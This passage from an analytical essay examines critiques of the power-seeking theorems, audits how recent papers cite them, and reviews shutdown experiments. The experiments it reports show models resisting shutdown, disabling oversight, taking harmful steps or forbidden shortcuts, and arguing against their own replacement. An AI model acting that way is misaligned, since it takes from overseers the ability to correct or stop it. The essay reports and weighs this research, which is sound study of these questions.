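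Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the threat by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dream states are much the same and value them equally. If every dream state has the same reward, a hundred of them are worth no more than one, and the share of reward functions that favour entering falls back to 24%. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. Anyone who counts a hundred dream states as one has to explain why the states in the rooms should count separately.

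The Dreamland example is a more colourful version of the LessWrong commenter's objection about a log of dead buttons. Turner replied that realistic goals would ignore the log. That is a sensible reply to Dreamland too, but it relies on knowing something about the goals. The result of the count depends on which outcomes an agent cares about separately, and the theorems can't determine that.

Dreamland is less convincing as a fix for real machines. Nobody will pay for an AI that goes to sleep as soon as it is switched on, so developers would keep adjusting it until it did some work, and the resulting goals would no longer be a fair sample of all the arrangements. The model also makes Dreamland permanent by definition, but a real computer needs electricity, so an agent that cared about staying in its favourite dream would have a reason to protect the power supply.

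### Counting goals and training them

Thorstad's last objection is to the method of counting itself. He describes an agent that gives a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to rooms A and B, 1 to rooms C and D, and 0 to the start and the two halls. This agent shuts itself down, but swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms on the right makes it go right instead.

These eight rewards can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them and ties for best in another 149. In the remaining 1,210, or 72%, something else is better. But as Thorstad writes, the agent maximises the values it has, not a rearrangement of them. The other arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

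Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and in 18 of them one of the crimes is the best choice. Thinking of more crimes would raise that proportion without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

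In a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain the goals of future systems. Instrumental convergence might therefore be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the goals AI systems actually get. They also think that anyone who expects those goals to be essentially arbitrary should give clearer reasons than people have so far.

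Turner and colleagues can accept most of this, since their paper has similar caveats and Turner later turned against counting arguments. A better reply to the old lady example is that Thorstad can be confident about his own values because they came from an upbringing, and people have long experience of how upbringings turn out. They have no comparable experience with superhuman agents, and training may not select safe goals. If training does not produce the intended goals, it matters whether most of the alternatives are harmless, and the theorems offer some reason to doubt that they are. This reply still needs evidence that training misses the intended goals, and by how much.

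Thorstad is right to insist on the second part. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or value something else so much that realistic gains in it would outweigh that concern.

In the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) gives thinner evidence that advanced systems won't be like this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. The model's ability to recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described one to it is evidence of moral understanding.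 But an agent could know that a plan is wrong and carry it out anyway, and Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

### If the goals really were random

Gallow and Tarsney grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody knows anything about an agent's goals, and ask what it would probably do.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Every possible world has the same expected value for her, high and low values are equally likely, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. This resembles the independent rewards in the early versions of the theorems. Sia can also care about which action she takes. For example, she might prefer to continue calculating $\pi$ rather than stop to take humanity apart for its atoms.

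If Sia makes a single choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is slightly more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. Suppose her desires also follow a normal distribution, and one action leads to one world for certain, another is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds, and a third is equally likely to lead to any of four. The chances that each is best are 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively. The third action's value is an average over four worlds, which is usually middling, so it is less often the best or the worst of the three.

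Gallow finds two more tendencies when Sia makes a series of decisions. She often prefers to keep her current desires, and she tends to favour options that leave her more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize on each of ten days and taking one ends the game, she has a 10% chance of taking the first, because she takes it only if it is her favourite of the ten.

That last tendency sounds like the one in the 2021 theorems, but Gallow shows that it is different from a tendency to stay alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. She can plan to take the safe option in any one of the five rounds or never take it, which gives her six possible plans. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally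 likely to adopt any of them, she will probably risk her life in the first round, because only pulling the trigger can lead to further choices.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds the most support for the preservation of one's desires, but even that is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The power-seeking theorems can't support either side, because their reward function never changes. Bales and colleagues add that Gallow's negative results have the same weakness as the arguments they target, since real AI systems won't draw their desires at random.

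Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He draws the agent's utility function at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Surviving generally gives an agent more power in this sense, assuming that a surviving agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

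Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. With ten outcomes, one option in his example lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

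| | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the option that rules an outcome out, while an agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the option that makes an outcome likelier. This is true whichever outcome that is, so all ten arrangements of the first agent's values favour the first option, and all ten arrangements of the second agent's values favour the second. Neither option is preferred for "most" goals in Turner and colleagues' sense, because that would require that in every orbit (the full set of arrangements of the same values), at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other option.

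The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, though the drawbacks of trying to gain it might still outweigh the benefits. Tarsney thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many competing powers, like the present one.

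Tarsney also replies to critics who complain that the formal results give no impressive probabilities. He says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". That is a reasonable point about stakes, but the theorems don't show that the chance is 50%. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it.

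### Do the critics cite the theorems correctly?

The test for citations applies to sceptics as much as to believers.

| Work | What it attributes to Turner and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Rushing | The idea of power as being positioned to achieve many goals | Accurate |
| Bales and colleagues | An attempt to prove formally that some behaviours are instrumentally convergent | Accurate |
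| Tarsney | Results that depend on assumptions about goals and environments | Accurate |
| Gallow | A definition of power as having more available options | Loosened |
| Thorstad | Results about shutdown at any discount rate, and an aim of proving that AI will seek power | Loosened |

Tarsney's verdict applies only to the 2021 paper. He says all four power-seeking papers assume that the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. This doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent scores only the final state of each region, or the main theorem of Turner and Tadepalli, which covers procedures that don't maximise anything.

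POWER measures how well an agent can do, not how many options it has. Gallow makes the small but consequential mistake of treating it as the number of options, and objects that more options take longer to think about. This is a fair objection to equating power with having options, but it doesn't affect POWER, because thinking time doesn't lower an optimal policy's reward unless the model includes a penalty for it.

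Thorstad reports the conjecture about accumulating resources as a conjecture and quotes the whole passage, but he is less careful elsewhere. He cites Turner and colleagues' paper as a source for the full argument that power-seeking agents will disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe, but they never make that argument. He also describes the power-seeking theorems in general as "aiming to formally prove that artificial agents will be power-seeking". He never mentions that Turner and colleagues expressly denied having proved this, although their denial would have helped his case.

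Thorstad's wording was milder in his 2024 working paper, which describes the theorems as an attempt to give "formal articulation" to the idea that AI agents are likely to seek power. But one of that paper's five challenges has a different problem. Thorstad objects that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity and yet simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. An MDP describes the task an agent faces, not how the agent thinks, so an optimal policy could come from a mind of any complexity. The 2026 paper does not include this challenge among its three.

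The 2026 paper contains two slips that don't affect its argument. Thorstad writes that "most" refers to most *involutions* of an agent's values, which are rearrangements that only swap states in pairs. The definition counts every rearrangement, and with eight states only 764 of the 40,320 rearrangements are involutions, including the one that leaves everything in place. He also twice lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the theorems that build on the 2021 model. According to his bibliography, this is a chapter by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider called "Could you merge with AI?", about the singularity and radical brain enhancement. The list of theorems at the start of the 2024 working paper doesn't include it.

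## Research papers of 2024 to 2026, and experiments cited as confirmation

Experiments can help show which goals AI systems actually acquire. Once developers had given language models tools and multi-step tasks, researchers could watch what a model did when someone told it to stop. Several of the resulting papers cite the power-seeking theorems, and some commentators treat the results as confirming the theorems.

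### How seven recent papers cite the theorems

Four of the seven papers report experiments. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted AI agents during programming work and asked them to stop. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents routine technical jobs with a tempting shortcut. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a better system should replace an older one. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) measured how far a short instruction changes a model's answers.

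The other three are theoretical. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for governing groups of AI agents. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is about what goes wrong when a reward function rewards steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *The Veto Variable* is about an agent's reasons to avoid human override.

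| Paper | Citing words | Follow-up theorems cited with them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biyani and colleagues | "Prior theory suggests that agents may resist shutdown" | Both | Loosened |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | "a theoretical basis for treating the empirical question" as well-defined | Krakovna and Kramar | Accurate |
| Migliarini and colleagues | "provided mathematical validation for this within MDPs" | None | Loosened |
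| Hoscilowicz | "systems might begin to pursue objectives not aligned with builders' intentions" | Krakovna and Kramar | Loosened |
| Pierucci and colleagues | "sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power over the environment" | None | Accurate |
| Marklund and colleagues | "A long-standing concern is that AI systems may resist shutdown" | None | Accurate |
| *The Veto Variable* | "most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not literally all" | Both | Accurate |

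Migliarini and colleagues use the phrase "mathematical validation" for the idea that even a benign agent may resist shutdown if it works out that it must stay on to succeed. One of the Longterm Wiki's reports uses the same phrase, and its citation is overstated as a result. Migliarini and colleagues' citation is only loosened, because they limit the validation to MDPs and mention optimal policies in the same sentence, but leave out "most" and the symmetries. Biyani and colleagues are cautious in the sentence quoted in the table, but they later cite the same eight works for the claim that avoiding shutdown is useful for "almost any goal", which is more than the theorems show.

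Hoscilowicz wrongly cites the theorems for the worry that AI systems will start to pursue unintended objectives as they become more capable. In the theorems, the reward function never changes and the policy is already optimal, so they have no bearing on how an objective might drift as a system improves. The paper treats the whole worry as a hypothesis to test, which makes the mistake less serious.

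The sentence from Pierucci and colleagues is almost identical to the one in Turner's abstract. It is its own paragraph, with no explanation of what the symmetries are, in a section headed "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". The heading presupposes that capable systems develop such goals, and a reader could easily take the theorem as the reason they do.

Marklund and colleagues cite Turner in a list of sources on worries about shutdown, along with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* and two newspaper and magazine stories. The 2025 preprint, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, has the same sentence and argument but does not cite Turner. Adding the citation did not change the argument, which relies on Bostrom, Omohundro and Russell.

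Only *The Veto Variable* mentions, where it cites the theorems, that their lead author has since argued against treating reward as what trained policies optimise. It also explains that "tends to" refers to orbits of objectives, not to any particular agent. Its one small error is that a later summary attributes the symmetries to the "reward distributions" instead of the environment.

None of these papers presents the theorems as proof of what AI systems will do. Neither did the research texts from 2021 to 2023, so there is no sign that citations in research papers have become worse, though both samples are too small and hand-picked to show a trend. Earlier texts mostly cited the theorems to support a conclusion about AI, while the experimental papers cite them as a reason to ask a question and then measure the answer. A loose citation does less harm in the experimental papers because their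 measurements don't depend on it.

### New theory that doesn't count goals

*The Veto Variable* cites the theorems only as supporting evidence that incentives to avoid shutdown are typical. Its main argument is about a single agent whose goal takes time to achieve. Let $X^*$ be how well the agent expects to do if nobody ever overrides it, $v$ the chance of an override, and $L$ the average amount an override would cost it. It then expects to achieve

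$$X^* - vL.$$

If $L$ is positive, the agent does better when people are less likely to step in. Suppose $X^*$ is 100, $v$ is 10% and an override loses the agent 40 on average. The agent expects 96, and it could gain up to 4 by preventing interference. But if overseers mostly catch its mistakes, so that an override gains it 20 on average, it expects 102 and has a reason to keep them involved. The argument therefore applies only to agents that see no benefit in being corrected. The paper calls such agents "settled" and says that how common they are is disputed.

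The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved another result of this kind, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press it if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button.

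Thorstad questions how much this shows about real agents, using his dog as an example. When the dog picks something up on a walk, it would rather eat it, other things being equal, but it drops it when asked. Its preference can change once its owner makes a request, and an AI system's preferences could depend on requests in the same way.

Both arguments rely on a premise about what one agent wants instead of a count of possible goals. Experiments can at least partly test that premise by checking whether a model defers when asked.

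### Shutdown experiments

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems from stated assumptions, so a language model's behavior can't make the proofs more or less correct. Experiments can only show whether real systems are close enough to those assumptions for the theorems to be useful. The Longterm Wiki's claim that experiments have narrowed the gap between optimal and trained policies depends on whether those experiments measured that gap.

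The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would switch them off. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

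When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over every other. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time after Palisade strengthened its instructions in October 2025. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment, but such a wide gap is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

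Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer requests on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained how to carry out the shutdown, and also when they told the models that its purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. The second result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, which should have increased resistance. Yet Palisade, according to Chin, found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, so the results evidently depend heavily on wording.

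Thorstad gives four reasons why the Palisade study offers little support for fears of catastrophe: the task was harmless, the evidence was a single study of a single task, the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions removed the problem. The point about one model holds only for runs in which the researchers had told the models to comply. Before they added that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted in most runs.

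The complaint about a single task is weaker since October 2026, when Biyani and colleagues published a much broader test. They used recordings of agents working on 150 tasks, 50 each from two standard programming benchmarks and a collection of real developers' sessions. In each of 63,000 tests, they inserted one of six requests to stop at one of ten points in a recording and noted how one of seven models responded. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator.

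The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one benchmark. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Without the signature check, most rates of non-compliance were much higher. On the benchmark where Qwen had failed to comply 11.7% of the time, its rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Part of this is reasonable caution, because an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake requests in the files that agents were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 stopped for one.

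Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the agent said it failed to comply because the task came first. But in almost a fifth, the agent agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

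Other experimenters have also found that models' answers depend on their instructions. Hoscilowicz gave versions of Qwen3 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. One version showed such behaviour in 81.69% of its answers when a short addition to the prompt stressed uninterrupted completion of the task, and in 2.82% when the addition stressed openness and compliance.

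In the theorems, the reward function is fixed before the agent acts. A sentence in a prompt changes these models' behavior so much that it is hard to say what fixed reward function they could be following. Anyone applying the theorems to them has to decide whether the goal comes from training, the prompt or both.

Migliarini and colleagues tested whether models' recommendations are biased towards self-preservation. They asked 23 models to choose between an installed system and a replacement with slightly better test scores, and had each model play both roles. Thirteen of the 23 took their own side in both roles in more than 40% of scenarios, arguing against the replacement when they were the installed system and for it when they were the replacement. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept being replaced cut the share of scenarios in which it did this from 76.6% to 32.1%. For a version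 trained to reason at length, the same instruction cut the share from 33.2% to 3.2%.

This shows that a role can distort a model's judgement. But the experimenters gave the model no further goal that staying in service would help it achieve, so the results can't show that its self-preservation is *instrumental*, meaning that it resists replacement for the sake of something else.

### What would test the theorems' relevance

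One model's resistance to shutdown does not test the theorems, because they can't be used to predict what any single model will do. Resistance and compliance are equally consistent with the theorems, since staying on is best for many goals but not all, and a given model may have either kind of goal.

Most of these experiments also give the model a task that it can't finish if it is turned off. They are versions of Russell's coffee-fetching robot, with one goal, chosen so that staying on helps. They show whether a real model behaves as Russell's argument suggests, but they don't sample the range of goals that the theorems cover. Biyani and colleagues note that their test covers only goals given in the prompt, not goals that a model may have acquired in training.

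Researchers could test how trained goals are distributed by training many systems separately, putting each in an unfamiliar situation and recording which outcomes it brings about. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is right, the systems should favour the outcomes they never met in training about equally often. In CoinRun, the agent kept running to the end of the level, which suggests that systems won't favour those outcomes equally.

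Marklund and colleagues give another reason to expect a lopsided distribution. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and people choose things partly because of what they lead to. The learned function may therefore reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In their example, the agent has to wait in one state, pass through a second with a reward of −1, and collect a large reward in a third before starting again. Suppose the large reward is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. A round then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a step.

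If the learned function gives the middle state +1 instead of −1, going round appears to earn $21/102$, or about 0.21 a step, and stopping in the middle state appears to earn 1 a step. The agent therefore stops there for good and actually loses 1 on every step, the worst possible result. Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, the game Turner and Tadepalli used as their main example. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stayed on the top rung.

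That agent gave up nearly all its options because a systematic error in training, not a random draw, gave it a goal best achieved that way. The same kind of error could also lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If a person wants an agent to switch itself off, but the learned reward function rewards each step towards doing so, the agent may stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

Researchers would also need to test whether behaviour depends on the available options. They could vary only the number of final outcomes that shutdown would rule out. If an optimal agent can reach one shutdown state and $n$ other final states, it should end in shutdown for $1/(n+1)$ of the ways to assign any set of different rewards to those states. If the shutdown rate for trained systems fell in a similar way as $n$ grew, the theorems would have captured something about them. The systems' goals would have to come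 from training, however. If researchers instead described every assignment of rewards in a model's prompt, a model that simply followed instructions would reproduce the formula perfectly, but the spread of goals would have come from the researchers.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closest to testing whether behaviour responds to incentives. They gave ten models seven tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget, each with an approved method and a shortcut, and varied one condition at a time. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

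When the experimenters blocked the approved method, the share of runs with a shortcut rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In another comparison, the rules allowed the shortcut, and the models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness for one assigned task affects what the models do. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about many different final goals, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behaviour does not by itself confirm it.

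### The case for taking the experiments as support

Chin is more impressed by the evidence. Omohundro and Bostrom described this behaviour long before large language models existed. Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, later designed different experiments, and each found the expected kind of behaviour. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, and several of them took harmful steps to avoid being replaced. Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and signs that its developers were about to replace it. The model tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of tests, and in fewer than 1% when the researchers removed the instruction that stressed the goal.

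A prediction made in advance deserves more credit than an explanation found afterwards. In 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct. These results should have surprised anyone who took this to mean that a system wouldn't protect itself unless somebody built in the urge, but they wouldn't have surprised Omohundro. Chin claims that the tendency is real and measurable, not that the models want to live, and accepts that the researchers set up their scenarios to provoke rare behaviour.

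Other explanations also predict some of the same behaviour. Palisade suggested that training on maths and programming, which mainly rewards the final answer, may teach models to get around obstacles. A model trained this way might ignore a shutdown warning as it would any other obstacle, without working out that it needs to survive.

Training can also remove the behaviour. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the rate of harmful behaviour in one scenario where the model faced replacement from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that newer Claude models are at or near zero. Avoiding replacement would still have helped those models achieve their assigned goals, so the incentive alone is evidently not enough to produce the behaviour. Chin replies that Anthropic later found other kinds of misconduct, and infers that they had the same underlying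 motive. But one of them was helping a user commit fraud, which has no obvious connection with self-preservation.

People who count these experiments as confirmation should also say what would count against the theory. Pierucci and colleagues write that clear examples of fully intentional power-seeking are missing, probably because current systems aren't sophisticated enough rather than because the theory is wrong. They may be right, but if resistance confirms the theory and compliance only shows that a model isn't sophisticated enough yet, no result could count against it.

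The experiments give the informal thesis some support, mainly by showing that models sometimes bypass a restriction when that helps with a task. They add very little to the case for the 2021 theorems, because Omohundro's argument, which doesn't rely on counting reward functions, led people to expect the same behaviour.

Misbehaviour outside a staged test would be just as hard to count as confirmation of the theorems. Suppose an AI agent working for a company weakened the company's safety monitoring. Someone who already believes that AI seeks power might take this as confirmation, because the agent would then have more options. But an agent might do the same because it had misread its instructions or had learned to push past obstacles.

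The company would have to deal with such an agent whatever the cause of its behavior. A writer who cites Turner's theorems as proof that AI will resist oversight misreports the mathematics, but may still be right to worry about what AI agents will do.
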